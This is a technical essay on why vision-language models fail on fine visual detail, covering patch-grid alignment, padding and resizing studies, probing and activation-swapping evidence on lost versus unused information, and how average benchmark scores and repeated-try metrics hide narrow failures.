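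Ordinary pictures seldom contain grids that match the patches, but the position of the patch boundaries can still affect the result. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) calls this position the phase, and writes it as

φ = (dx, dy), where dx and dy run from 0 to P − 1

A grid of patches 14 pixels wide can sit in 14 × 14 = 196 different positions relative to an image, and a model normally uses only one. In *PPOM*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran classifiers based on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on the original picture and on copies shifted horizontally, vertically and diagonally. Averaging the predictions improved several existing methods without retraining. Some of that improvement could come from averaging itself, which often helps classifiers. Each extra copy also requires another run of the encoder.

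### Padding and enlarging the same picture

In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo put 1,000 ordinary test questions, 200 from each of five benchmarks, to ten open models with the original image and with changed versions of it. In the padding test, they placed the unchanged picture at the centre or in the top-left corner of a larger white canvas. They extended the canvas along one axis, making a long strip, or along both. In the scaling test, they enlarged the picture by computing new pixels from the existing ones. The versions ranged from 1.5 to 6 times the original size. People who compared a sample of them with the originals judged that nearly all still had the same meaning.

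The padding test adds patches and can move the patch boundaries. If the padded canvas exceeds the model's size limit, the picture inside it shrinks. The enlargement test spreads the same content over more patches.

Schild and de Melo use two metrics. The first, the Area Under the Scaling Curve (AUSC), considers only questions that the model answered correctly with the original image:

AUSC = 1/(M − 1) × Σ ½ [Acc(Tⱼ) + Acc(Tⱼ₊₁)]

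M is the number of sizes, the sum runs from j = 1 to M − 1, and Acc(Tⱼ) is the share of those questions that the model still answers correctly at size j. If a model keeps 90%, 80% and 70% of its correct answers at three sizes, its AUSC is (0.85 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.80. A model that never loses a correct answer scores 1.

The second, the Prediction Variance Score (PVS), considers the questions that the model got wrong:

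PVS(Tⱼ) = (wrong answers that become right with version Tⱼ) / (wrong answers with the original image)

These are the AUSC results for five of the models, with the padded pictures at the centre of the canvas.

| Model | Accuracy, original images | AUSC, padded on one axis | AUSC, padded on both axes | AUSC, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.4% | 0.858 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7% | 0.842 | 0.866 | 0.683 |
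| Llama-3.2-11B | 49.9% | 0.569 | 0.719 | 0.777 |
| Pixtral-12B | 49.9% | 0.521 | 0.707 | 0.890 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 35.2% | 0.723 | 0.673 | 0.751 |

Llama-3.2-11B and Pixtral-12B are equally accurate on the original images, but enlarging the images lowers Pixtral's accuracy much less than Llama's. Pixtral's weakness is padding. Qwen3-VL-8B handles padding well but loses nearly a third of its correct answers when images are enlarged. A test that used only padding or only enlargement would miss one of these weaknesses.

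Across the models, padding on one axis reduced accuracy by 5 to 18%, while padding on both reduced it by at most 10%. Padding on one axis produces fewer tokens, so it should have done less damage if the main problem were extra tokens distracting the model. Schild and de Melo conclude that unusual aspect ratios give patches positions that were rare in training. The table supports this for Llama and Pixtral, but accuracy barely differs between the two kinds of padding for the two Qwen models, and LLaVA does slightly better with padding on one axis.

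Shifted patch boundaries probably explain little of the loss from padding in the Qwen models. When the picture is in the top-left corner of the canvas, its patches stay almost unchanged, unless the canvas is so large that the model shrinks it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had an AUSC of 0.864 with pictures in that corner, about the same as with centred pictures, whose patches do shift.

White space itself might also confuse models. To check this, Schild and de Melo took high-resolution images and replaced everything irrelevant to the question with white. All the models did better. But this also removed distracting objects, which could have helped the models more than the white areas hurt them.

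Many of the Qwen models kept their correct answers less often on CharXiv and MathVerse, which consist of charts and mathematical diagrams, than on the other three benchmarks. This pattern is consistent with small details being the most fragile, but it did not hold for every model, and nobody has labelled these questions by the size of the detail they depend on.

### How many recovered answers are lucky guesses

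Llama-3.2-11B answered 50.1% of the questions incorrectly with the original images. It got only 11.4% of all questions wrong in every version and the other 38.7% right in at least one, so about 77% of its original errors were recoverable. Schild and de Melo conclude that only a small fraction of errors come from fundamental limits on reasoning.

Repeated guessing would produce a similar result. If a model has a chance p of guessing correctly each time, and its guesses are independent, the chance of at least one correct guess in n attempts is

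1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a question with four options, p is 0.25, and five random guesses have a 76% chance of including the right answer. On yes-or-no questions, which make up one of the five benchmarks, the chance is 97%. Open questions are much harder to guess.

In the paper's figures for Llama, the average change turned 8.3% of all questions from wrong to right, or about 17% of the questions it had got wrong. At that rate, eight independent attempts would recover 77% of the errors. The study used more than eight versions, since its appendix gives eight levels of padding as an example and there were four padding arrangements as well as enlargement. With 32 independent attempts, almost every error would disappear, so Llama's errors persist more than pure guesses would. Even so, a recovery of 77% over that many attempts doesn't show that the model could really answer those questions.

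(The PVS that the paper lists for Llama is 0.477, almost three times as high as 17%, though by the definition above the two should match. The listed figure probably counts answers that became right at any of several sizes. If it were the average for a single version, Llama's accuracy would have risen to about 57% under these changes, and the paper reports a fall.)

Schild and de Melo don't report a control for this. The obvious one is to ask the same question about the unchanged image as many times as there were changed versions, and count how many errors disappear. They also don't report the sampling temperature, which sets how random a model's output is. Even at a temperature of zero, a model that can't work out the answer can respond differently to each version because of irrelevant pixel differences, and it will sometimes be right. Counting how often one wrong answer changed to another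 would help detect this, because a model that switches at random among four options should move from a wrong answer to another wrong one twice as often as to the right one.

The losses are better evidence than the recoveries. On average, a changed version turned 17.3% of Llama's answers from right to wrong, about twice as many as it turned from wrong to right. Randomness alone would move equal numbers in both directions, since either of two identical runs could count as the original. The net loss of 9 percentage points is therefore an effect of the changed images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 8.6% of answers went from right to wrong and 6.7% from wrong to right, a net loss of about 2 points.

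Padding or enlarging an image changes several things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the cause of a changed answer. *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (2026) compares two small changes in size, one that alters how the model divides the image and one that doesn't. If the first changes more answers than the second, the division is responsible, not the resizing itself. Other studies also found that answers are unstable, whatever the cause. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025) found substantial instability under changes that preserve both the image's content and the question's meaning. *Res-Bench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much accuracy fluctuates between neighbouring sizes, using 14,400 samples at 12 resolutions.

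### Simple shapes and distorted pictures

Researchers noticed that vision-language models struggled with fine spatial detail well before they had tests like these. In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) gave four commercial models seven tasks that people find trivial, such as deciding whether two circles overlap or counting how often two lines cross. The models averaged 58% accuracy, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 78%. GPT-4o counted the crossings correctly only 42% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three possible answers.

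The errors depended mainly on the distance between shapes, not on image size. On the line task, results were similar for images 384, 768 and 1,152 pixels wide, while some models were almost perfect when shapes were far enough apart. Nearby shapes are more likely to share a patch, so the encoding may lose detail, but the language model could also be making poor use of a good encoding. The researchers favoured the second explanation because the encoders of two small open models retained the necessary information.

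Recent models still fail badly on some visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models from the first half of 2026 on 85 problems that require looking at a picture repeatedly, such as counting connected shapes or following a path. GPT-5.5 did best, with 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Three people averaged 96.1%. The makers of both models have since released newer ones. The exam presents each picture in only one form, so we can't tell from the results how much of the gap comes from patches or resizing and how much from difficulty keeping track of what one has already looked at.

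*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models on images from two benchmarks, applying 49 kinds of distortion, most of them at three strengths. The table gives average losses for nine of the models on 869 questions from MMBench, a multiple-choice test of perception and reasoning.

| Distortion | Average loss, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Strong darkening | 1.6 |
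| Conversion to greyscale | 3.2 |
| Left-right flip | 6.9 |
| Mild glass blur | 8.1 |
| Inverted colours | 10.1 |
| Upside-down flip | 10.3 |

The worst distortions stretched or resampled the image. At its strongest setting, one called "upsample" cost up to 34 points.

Not all of these losses are encoding failures. A left-right flip changes the correct answer to a question about which object is on the left, and inverting the colours changes the answer to any question about colour. Glass blur is more informative because it moves pixels only short distances, which leaves the answers to most questions unchanged. On average it did more damage at the mildest setting than at the two stronger ones, so loss of detail can't be the whole explanation.

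Saxena and colleagues suggest that moving or resampling pixels produces patches unlike those in the encoder's training data, whereas darkening leaves the arrangement within each patch intact. They didn't test this hypothesis, for example by repeating the distortions with a different patch size. They found that a model's family mattered more than its number of parameters. Strong downsampling, which shrinks the image and discards detail, lowered scores by an average of 9.7 points for the InternVL models and 4.9 for the Qwen models. Among the three InternVL models, the largest failed severely under about as many distortions as the smallest.

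## Whether the information is lost or only unused

Take two large photos that differ only in one small letter, an E in one and an F in the other. If resizing reduces the letter to a single pixel, the two photos can end up with the same pixel values and therefore the same embeddings. A deterministic model, one that always gives the same output for the same input, must then give both photos the same answer. If e is the encoding and f is the rest of the model,

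e(x₁) = e(x₂) implies f(e(x₁)) = f(e(x₂)).

The two photos share an encoding but have different correct answers, "E" and "F", so the model gets at least one wrong, regardless of its size or how long it trained. Random sampling can't raise average accuracy on the two photos above 50%, because the probabilities of answering "E" and "F" add up to at most 1. If k photos with k different correct answers share an encoding, the limit is 1/k.

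Text encoding rarely loses information. A tokenizer that can turn its tokens back into the original text must give different texts different tokens, so the letters of "strawberry" can always be recovered. In most visual errors, too, the encodings of the two pictures differ, but the model doesn't use the difference, perhaps because it is in a form that is hard to use, as with grids that line up with the patches. More training might then fix the error.

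### Pictures with similar embeddings

An early attempt to trace errors to the encoder used pairs of pictures that look different to people but have similar embeddings. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how similar the two pictures in a pair were under two encoders: CLIP, which most open models used at the time, and DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. They kept pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2, where 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. They then wrote 300 questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

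A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly, which random guessing would achieve 25% of the time. Only GPT-4V and Gemini scored higher. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. A model that gives the same answer for both pictures gets half the questions right but none of the pairs, so scores below 25% suggest that the models often failed to tell the pictures apart.

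Tong and colleagues concluded that CLIP could be a bottleneck. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which use CLIP, tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP (correlations above 0.7). But two embeddings with a similarity of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart. CLIP's similarity score also compares only one summary embedding per picture, whereas LLaVA-1.5 passes 576 patch embeddings to its language model. The pairs therefore show where the encoder is weak, but they don't establish that the detail is missing from its output.

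### Reading information with a classifier

Researchers can look for the missing detail inside the model. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 197 pairs of pictures. One pair showed a normal ostrich and an ostrich edited to have three legs, with the question "How many legs does this animal have?" The model answered correctly for 138 of the normal pictures but only 6 of the edited ones, and it usually gave the familiar number for both.

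To find out whether the third leg registered at all, one can train a simple classifier, often called a probe:

1. Run the model on many pictures with known counts, and save its internal values at one layer.
2. Train the classifier to predict the count from those values, leaving the model itself unchanged.
3. Check its accuracy on pictures it has not seen.
4. Apply it to the three-legged ostrich. If it predicts 3 where the model answered 2, the values probably contained evidence of the third leg.

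Zhou and colleagues trained a classifier for every layer, using the values at the last position of the prompt. They then looked at the errors in which the model gave the familiar number, considering only layers where the classifier was over 90% accurate on new pictures. In 49.8% of these errors for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, and 62.5% for the 7B version, a classifier gave the correct count a probability above 50% at some intermediate layer.

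If a classifier reads the leg count from a layer, no earlier step can have removed that information, because each layer computes its values from the ones before. Later layers may not use it, though. A classifier that gives the right count might instead rely on something other than the legs, such as traces of editing that mark the picture as unusual. A powerful classifier could also do the counting itself. A large network trained on raw pixels might count legs well, which would show only that the legs are visible. If the classifier fails, the information may still be present, because the classifier may be too simple or given values from the wrong part of the network.

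### Swapping internal values

Activation swapping tests whether particular values affect the answer. With the ostriches, it works like this:

1. Run the model on the three-legged picture and save its values at one layer.
2. Run it on the two-legged picture, and replace its values at that layer with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and see whether the output has moved towards 3.

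Zhou and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, replacing only the values at the last position of the prompt. They measured the change in the difference between the model's scores for the two counts. Swaps in layers 4 to 10 had almost no effect. The average change was 0.067 after layer 26, 0.223 after layer 27 and 0.301 at the end. A change of 0.301 multiplies the odds of the edited count against the familiar one by

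e^0.301 ≈ 1.35,

which usually isn't enough to change the answer. This is unsurprising, because the model had mostly answered incorrectly on the edited pictures too. The effect at the last layer is also guaranteed, since a swap there simply reproduces the output for the edited picture. The informative result is how late the effect begins.

In *Measuring and Predicting Image-Token Repair Boundaries in Vision-Language Models*, Bhutani, Gupta and colleagues (2026) chose questions that a model answered correctly with a clear picture and incorrectly with a blurred, noisy or dark copy. During the run on the bad copy, they replaced the values at all the image positions with those from the run on the clear picture.

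Across seven models, replacing the image values restored 92 to 100% of the answers at the earliest layer tested and 0 to 2% at the latest. Replacing the values at the text positions after the image restored 1 to 3% at the earliest layer and 99 to 100% at the latest. Replacing the image values lost half its effect around layer 10 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5, layer 14 of 28 in Qwen2-VL and layer 26 of 48 in Gemma 4 12B. By then, the model has apparently copied the information it uses to answer into the text positions.

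In the five models where Bhutani and colleagues checked this, classifiers could still read answers from the internal values at layers where swapping the image values no longer changed the model's answer. This is the clearest evidence here that information can be readable without affecting the answer. The two studies seem to disagree about which layers matter because Zhou and colleagues replaced values at a text position and left the information about the two-legged ostrich in the image positions, where later layers could still read it.

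If swapping values changes the answer, the replaced values can influence it, but they may contain much more than the detail in question. If the answer stays the same, the model may be getting the same information from another position.

Bhutani and colleagues also ran noisy pictures through Restormer, a program that removes noise. Of the errors that the clear picture's values could repair, the cleaned pictures fixed 57% for LLaVA-1.5 and 70% for Qwen2-VL. Restormer had no access to the clear pictures, so apart from lucky guesses, the noisy ones must still have contained enough information to answer those questions.

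### Encoders that do better than the whole model

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compares vision-language models with their own encoders on six visual tasks. In three of them, the model sees a marked point in one picture and must choose the matching point from four in another. To test the encoder alone, the researchers compared the embedding at the marked point with those at the four candidates and chose the most similar. They also ran the full model with a blank image to see how well it could guess. The table gives the results for DINOv2 combined with the language model Vicuna.

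| Task | Encoder alone | Full model | Full model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two views of a scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Choose the closer of two objects | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match art styles | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Find the picture with a different object | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

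The full model did little better with the picture than without it, and sometimes did worse. Only the depth task needed any training to read the encoder's output, so a classifier can't have learned the other five tasks by itself. The information also remained available through most of the language model, where the same comparisons generally still worked.

The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the full model, because the researchers gave the encoder test the locations of the points, while the full model had to find the marks and read their labels. *DepthLM*, a study of distance estimation, identifies working out which pixel a question refers to as one of two main bottlenecks. Fu and colleagues also took these models from earlier work, whose developers had trained only the projection layer and left the pretrained encoder and language model unchanged, so the language model's poor use of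 the embeddings isn't surprising. But encoders also did better than the full models in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose makers had trained the encoder for use in the full model.

### Why the estimates differ

Other studies estimate how many errors occur even though the information is present. In *Encoded but Unused*, Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect evidence of an object and of its colour, material or shape. In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) used POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is in a picture, and applied the model's own output step to its middle layers to see which answer those layers favoured. Both studies include Qwen2.5-VL-7B, as does Zhou and colleagues' work.

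| Study | Question | Errors with the correct answer readable |
|---|---|---|
| Veikherman and colleagues | What colour, material or shape is it? | 70.0% |
| Zhang | Is the object in the picture? | 91.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues | How many are there, in an edited picture? | 62.5% of errors that gave the familiar number |

The model is the same, so the differences must come from the tasks and methods. Zhang's figure of 91% is probably too high. The middle layers favoured "yes" in 95 to 100% of cases where models wrongly answered "no", but favoured "no" in fewer than 5% of cases where models wrongly answered "yes". The middle layers may lean towards "yes" whatever the picture shows, in which case the 91% would largely reflect how many of the missed questions had "yes" as the correct answer.

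Zhang also swapped values and almost never changed an answer (0 of 50 attempts for LLaVA-1.5, 0 of 44 for Qwen2.5-VL and at most 1 of 50 for InternVL3). The paper concludes that the readable answers in the middle layers have no causal role, but the test could hardly have succeeded. Zhang took the replacement values only from questions that the model had answered correctly and whose correct answer was the opposite of the correct answer to the missed question. If a model had wrongly said no, Zhang inserted values from a run in which it had rightly said no, and counted only a change to yes as a success. Zhang chose this design to avoid transplanting an answer, but with only two possible answers, the inserted values reinforce the mistake.

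El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, did change answers by altering internal values. They trained classifiers to predict the number of objects from the internal values of four small models, then shifted those values in the direction that distinguished the correct count from the wrong one. This raised accuracy on all four synthetic datasets, while shifts in random directions lowered it, so the direction does influence the answer. However, the researchers needed the correct count to choose the direction, so the result doesn't show that the models could have supplied that count themselves.

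Veikherman and colleagues' estimate is the most careful, because it allows for mistakes by the classifier. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, the classifiers found no evidence of the correct answer in 15.6% of errors, which suggests that the other 84.4% were failures to use it. To test this, the researchers added noise to the object in each picture, after which the classifiers found no evidence about 69.3% of the time (the rate implied by their published bound). If the classifiers do at least that well when the evidence is really missing, the share of errors without it is at most

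15.6 / 69.3 ≈ 22.5%,

so at least 77.5% were failures to use it. The same calculation gives at least 61.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The assumption could fail if the classifiers infer an attribute from the object, for example by associating bananas with yellow.

The results differ for questions that require outside knowledge. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, tested four models on factual questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos, paintings, plants and animals. They first checked whether the model recognised the subject by asking whether it was, for example, a pale tussock moth, then repeating the question with three wrong names. If the model recognised the subject but got the fact wrong, they asked the factual question again, this time naming the subject.

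| Result | Plants and animals | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 6.4–26.4% | 9.2–22.7% |
| Recognised it, but knew the fact only when given the name | 13.0–21.3% | 14.4–21.0% |
| Recognised it, but got the fact wrong even with the name | 50.7–63.8% | 36.8–37.7% |

These are shares of all the questions, including those answered correctly. Missing facts make up the largest group and have little to do with how the model encodes pictures. The middle row is closest to unused information, since the model recognises the subject and can recall the fact but doesn't connect the two. Failure to recognise a subject is ambiguous, because the model may have seen a moth clearly but never learned its name.

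All these methods except Vo and colleagues' questions require access to a model's internal values. The evidence therefore comes from open models with 1 to 24 billion parameters, and the balance between lost and unused information could differ in larger commercial models.

### Choosing a repair

If two inputs have identical encodings, the language model cannot tell them apart unless the encoder or its input changes, for example through a higher resolution, a crop or a different encoder. Further training of the language model can at best teach it to guess the more common answer.

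Tong and colleagues tried adding DINOv2 to a LLaVA model that used CLIP. Blending the two sets of embeddings made the model better at visual detail but worse at following instructions. Alternating visual tokens from the two encoders improved visual detail without making the model worse at following instructions. But a better encoder isn't always enough. DINOv2 was the best encoder in five of Fu and colleagues' six tasks, yet the full model built on it was not the best in any of them. One likely reason is that Tong and colleagues trained their model to use the new embeddings, whereas Fu and colleagues kept their language model fixed.

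If the information is present but unused, the natural repair is more training with the existing encoder. Fu and colleagues trained the encoder, the projection layer and the language model separately on 5,000 examples per task, adjusting the same number of parameters each time. On most tasks, training the language model produced the largest improvement. *DepthLM* reports that ordinary fine-tuning on text answers, without a new architecture, made much smaller models more than twice as accurate at estimating distances as most advanced vision-language models. Even a weak encoding may not need replacing. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) found that the language model could largely make up for visual embeddings that researchers had deliberately weakened.

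Some repairs need no training. Veikherman and colleagues increased a model's attention to the relevant object, which corrected 25.2% of errors where their classifiers had detected the evidence and 12% of those where they had not. The diagnosis therefore helps predict which errors this repair can fix, but the repair leaves most errors of both kinds uncorrected. It also requires the object's location. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) instead uses the model's own attention to find and highlight relevant regions, and reports consistent gains across several model families.

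Before replacing an encoder, developers can keep it fixed, train only the later parts of the model, and test the result on new pictures. If accuracy rises well above the trained model's accuracy with a blank image, the encoder was already supplying useful information. The blank-image comparison matters because training can raise a score without improving the model's use of the picture. Fu and colleagues found that training the language model also reduced its preference for particular answer letters, which can have this effect. If accuracy doesn't rise, the encoder may be at fault, but the training may also have been too short or the examples too few.

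## Why average scores rarely reveal these failures

Developers can repair an encoding failure only after they notice it, and most of them watch for problems through benchmark scores. A benchmark score is an average over slices, subsets of questions that share a property such as a number format or an image size. Divide a test into slices that don't overlap. If slice s makes up a share wₛ of the questions and the model gets a fraction eₛ of them wrong, the total error rate is

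E = Σ wₛ × eₛ

Take a test of 14,000 questions, about the size of MMLU, and a model that scores 90%. Suppose that 28 of the questions, or 0.2%, contain numbers in a format the model can't read. If it fails all 28, when it would otherwise have got 90% of them right, its score falls by

0.002 × (1.0 − 0.1) = 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points.

The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary if the test used a different random sample of questions. Here it is

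√(0.9 × 0.1 / 14,000) ≈ 0.0025, or 0.25 points.

The loss is therefore smaller than the ordinary uncertainty in the score. The table repeats the calculation for slices of other sizes.

| Share of the test | Questions | Loss from total failure | Loss in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 7 | 0.05 points | 0.2 |
| 0.2% | 28 | 0.18 points | 0.7 |
| 0.5% | 70 | 0.45 points | 1.8 |
| 1% | 140 | 0.90 points | 3.6 |

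Developers often compare two versions of a model on the same questions, which removes the variation that comes from using different questions. But some answers still change by chance. If 3% of answers on a 14,000-question test change from right to wrong this way and another 3% change from wrong to right, that is 420 answers in each direction. The difference between the two counts typically varies by √840, or about 29 questions, which is more than the roughly 25 lost to the blind spot.

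The failure is obvious when the 28 questions are looked at separately. If a model with 90% accuracy made its errors at random, its chance of getting all 28 wrong would be 0.1²⁸, which is effectively zero. Averaging hides this evidence because it discards which questions the model got wrong.

The formula also limits how large a hidden failure can be. No term in the sum is negative, so eₛ can't exceed E / wₛ. A model can score 90% and still fail every question in any one slice that makes up less than a tenth of the test. At 99%, the limit on the slice's size is one hundredth of the test, which here is still 140 questions.

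### Input types that a test leaves out

A slice can also be missing from the test altogether. If one in 10,000 inputs in ordinary use is of a certain type, a random sample of 1,000 inputs contains none of that type with probability

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90.

If a blind spot affects one input in 10,000, a random sample would need about 30,000 inputs for a 95% chance of including even one affected input, and a single wrong answer would look like any other mistake.

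The same calculation limits what a perfect score can show. If a model fails with probability p on each input, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

p ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. A model that answers 1,000 questions without a mistake could still have a failure rate of about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in every million requests. The usual formula for the standard error is misleading here, because with no observed failures it gives zero. As *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out, an estimated error of zero doesn't establish that the true chance of success is exactly one.

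By the 3/n rule, supporting a claim of 99.999% reliability would take about 300,000 trials without a failure. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues looked for a method that needed fewer trials. They tested models including gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on school maths problems whose details can be varied, and found that a small subset of the inputs caused most of the failures. By sampling those inputs more often, they needed up to 156 times fewer trials than with uniform sampling. To calculate the overall failure rate from such a sample, each kind of input must be weighted by its true share, as in the formula for E. They also found that models with indistinguishable accuracy on standard benchmarks could have substantially different failure rates.

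All of these calculations assume that the test is a random sample of the inputs people send, but benchmarks rarely are. Adding more questions in the same format won't cover a type of input that the format excludes. MGSM, the multilingual version of GSM8K, includes Bengali, Telugu and Thai, which have their own digits, but it uses only the Hindu-Arabic digits 0 to 9. Reddy and colleagues note that this is sensible for measuring the effect of language alone. But a model could do as well in Bengali as in English on MGSM and still fail when a Bengali speaker types Bengali digits. In a regression by Reddy and colleagues covering three large models, switching to Bengali digits cut the odds of a correct answer to about a ninth.

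Input types missing from a benchmark are not necessarily rare in the world. In samples that Reddy and colleagues drew from four large collections of training text, an average of 12.2% of digits were Perso-Arabic and 9.1% were Devanagari.

Cleaning up a test can also remove a slice of the inputs. Reddy and colleagues started with 500 arithmetic problems and dropped 109 with very large numbers because every model in a preliminary check had failed them. That made sense for comparing formats, since a problem that every model fails can't reveal a difference between them. In a general benchmark, the same step would delete the evidence that models have trouble with very large numbers.

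### Cancellation and smoothing

When developers update a model, its score changes by the sum of the changes in each slice, weighted by the slice's share of the questions, so gains in some slices can offset losses in others. Suppose an update raises accuracy by 4 points on 5% of the questions and lowers it by 90 points on the 0.2% slice from the earlier example. The improvement adds 0.20 points and the failure subtracts 0.18, so the published score goes up by 0.02.

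An average score can hide many changed answers because gains and losses cancel out. When Schild and de Melo padded and enlarged pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy fell by only about 2 points, although about 15% of its answers switched between right and wrong. Counting gains and losses separately would reveal this instability, even when they are equal and the score doesn't change.

Smoothing also hides errors that recur at regular intervals. For example, a ten-point moving average hides GPT-5's better accuracy on numbers whose length is a multiple of three. Any ten consecutive lengths include either three or four multiples of three. If a model scored 80% at those lengths and 60% at all others, the moving average would move between 66% and 68%, and most readers would take this variation for noise. A nine-point average always includes exactly three multiples of three, so the line would be flat.

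The choice of test values can hide a periodic failure even without averaging. In the experiment with coloured grids, accuracy dropped when the cells were a multiple of 14 or 16 pixels wide, depending on the model. A researcher who tested only the round values of 50, 100 and 150 pixels would have missed every drop.

### Scores from repeated tries

Researchers increasingly run each task several times and report two scores. *Claw-Eval* (2026) defines pass@k as the share of tasks that a model solves in at least one of k tries, and pass^k as the share that it solves in all k. If a model has the same chance p of solving a task on each independent try, then for that task

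pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

With p = 0.9 and four tries, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 65.6%.

For current models, the gap between solving a task at least once and solving it every time can be very wide. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results on 507 business workflow tasks, with 20 tries at each. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once (pass@20) but only 17.6% on all 20 tries (pass^20). GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single tries, with 58.3%, but second on pass^20, with 46.9%, just behind Claude Opus 5 at 47.5%.

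Astra's two figures also show that an average can reveal little about individual tasks. Astra solves nearly half of the tasks almost every time, so it must fail most of its attempts at the rest, and few tasks can have a success rate near the 58.3% average. If it had a 58.3% chance of solving each task, it would succeed 20 times in a row on only about 0.002% of them.

Repeating tasks exposes some blind spots but not others. Suppose an encoding makes a model fail the same 2% of tasks on every try. This lowers pass@1, pass@k and pass^k by 2 points each, so the gap between them doesn't change and more tries won't reveal the failure. The gap widens when an encoding leaves the model guessing. A model that picks at random among four options has a 99.7% chance of being right at least once in 20 tries, so the failure is almost invisible in pass@20 but clear in pass^20, which requires all 20 tries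 to be right.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) raises the same concern about guessing on problems with numerical answers. It instead proposes plotting, for each fraction, the share of tasks that a model solves in at least that fraction of its tries. This curve separates tasks the model never solves from those it solves half the time, which a single average can't do.

Many evaluations omit even basic figures. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many studies of AI agents report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and too rarely state how many runs they used.

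### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind released a benchmark in November 2026 that combines repeated tries with variations of each question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes its 544 simple prompts, some with pictures, arranged in 136 families of four. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign.

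Of the 18 models tested, the top five answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on single tries. On the consistency score, called family pass^4, the same five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

The consistency score is much stricter than its name suggests. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explains that a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four tries, which requires 16 correct answers. If a model had the same chance p of getting each answer right, and its errors were independent, it would get credit for a share p¹⁶ of the families. For p between 0.96 and 0.98, this is between 52% and 72%.

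The top five models did much better than they would have if their errors were evenly spread. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of them, was right on 97.8% of single tries. Evenly spread errors would have given it about 70%, but it scored 92.4%. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a small number of families, while it answers the great majority without a mistake. A drop from 97% to 86% points to particular questions that models find hard, rather than random slips on any question.

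DeepMind sampled each prompt six times and presumably estimated the score from every possible set of four answers. If a model gets five of the six right, only 5 of the 15 sets contain no error. One mistake among a family's 24 answers would therefore remove two thirds of its credit, which helps explain why weaker models score so low. The lowest consistency score was 18.6%, although the same model solved nearly 99% of the families at least once. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%.

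The scores don't measure how often models fail on easy questions in general, because the researchers chose questions that models had already failed. Each family consists of a seed question and three others made from it. The researchers kept a seed question only if any of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The five were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Google's Gemini 3.1. Most easy questions that people ask would presumably not have passed this filter. Some questions also passed by chance. If each model had a 1% chance of error on every try, a question would still have had an 18% chance of passing over the 20 tries.

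People also missed some questions. At least three of four human raters had to answer each seed question correctly, and according to Faisal, the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, lower than the best models. This figure can't be compared with the 85.8% because it doesn't require 16 correct answers in a row.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) attributes 31% of all wrong answers to misjudging a position, direction or path, and another 23% to miscounting objects. Pictures appear in 58% of the prompts, so a majority of errors would be expected to be visual, but not quite as many as 73%. Kelly and colleagues also found that extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

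That pattern would appear if resizing or patches had removed the detail, since reasoning can't restore it. But it would also appear if the detail reached the language model and the model failed to use it, or if the model lost track of which objects it had already counted. The benchmark can't separate these explanations, because the variations within a family change the wording, the objects or the layout, so the content changes along with the encoding. Isolating the encoding would have required asking the same question about the same picture at several sizes, or shifted by a few pixels.

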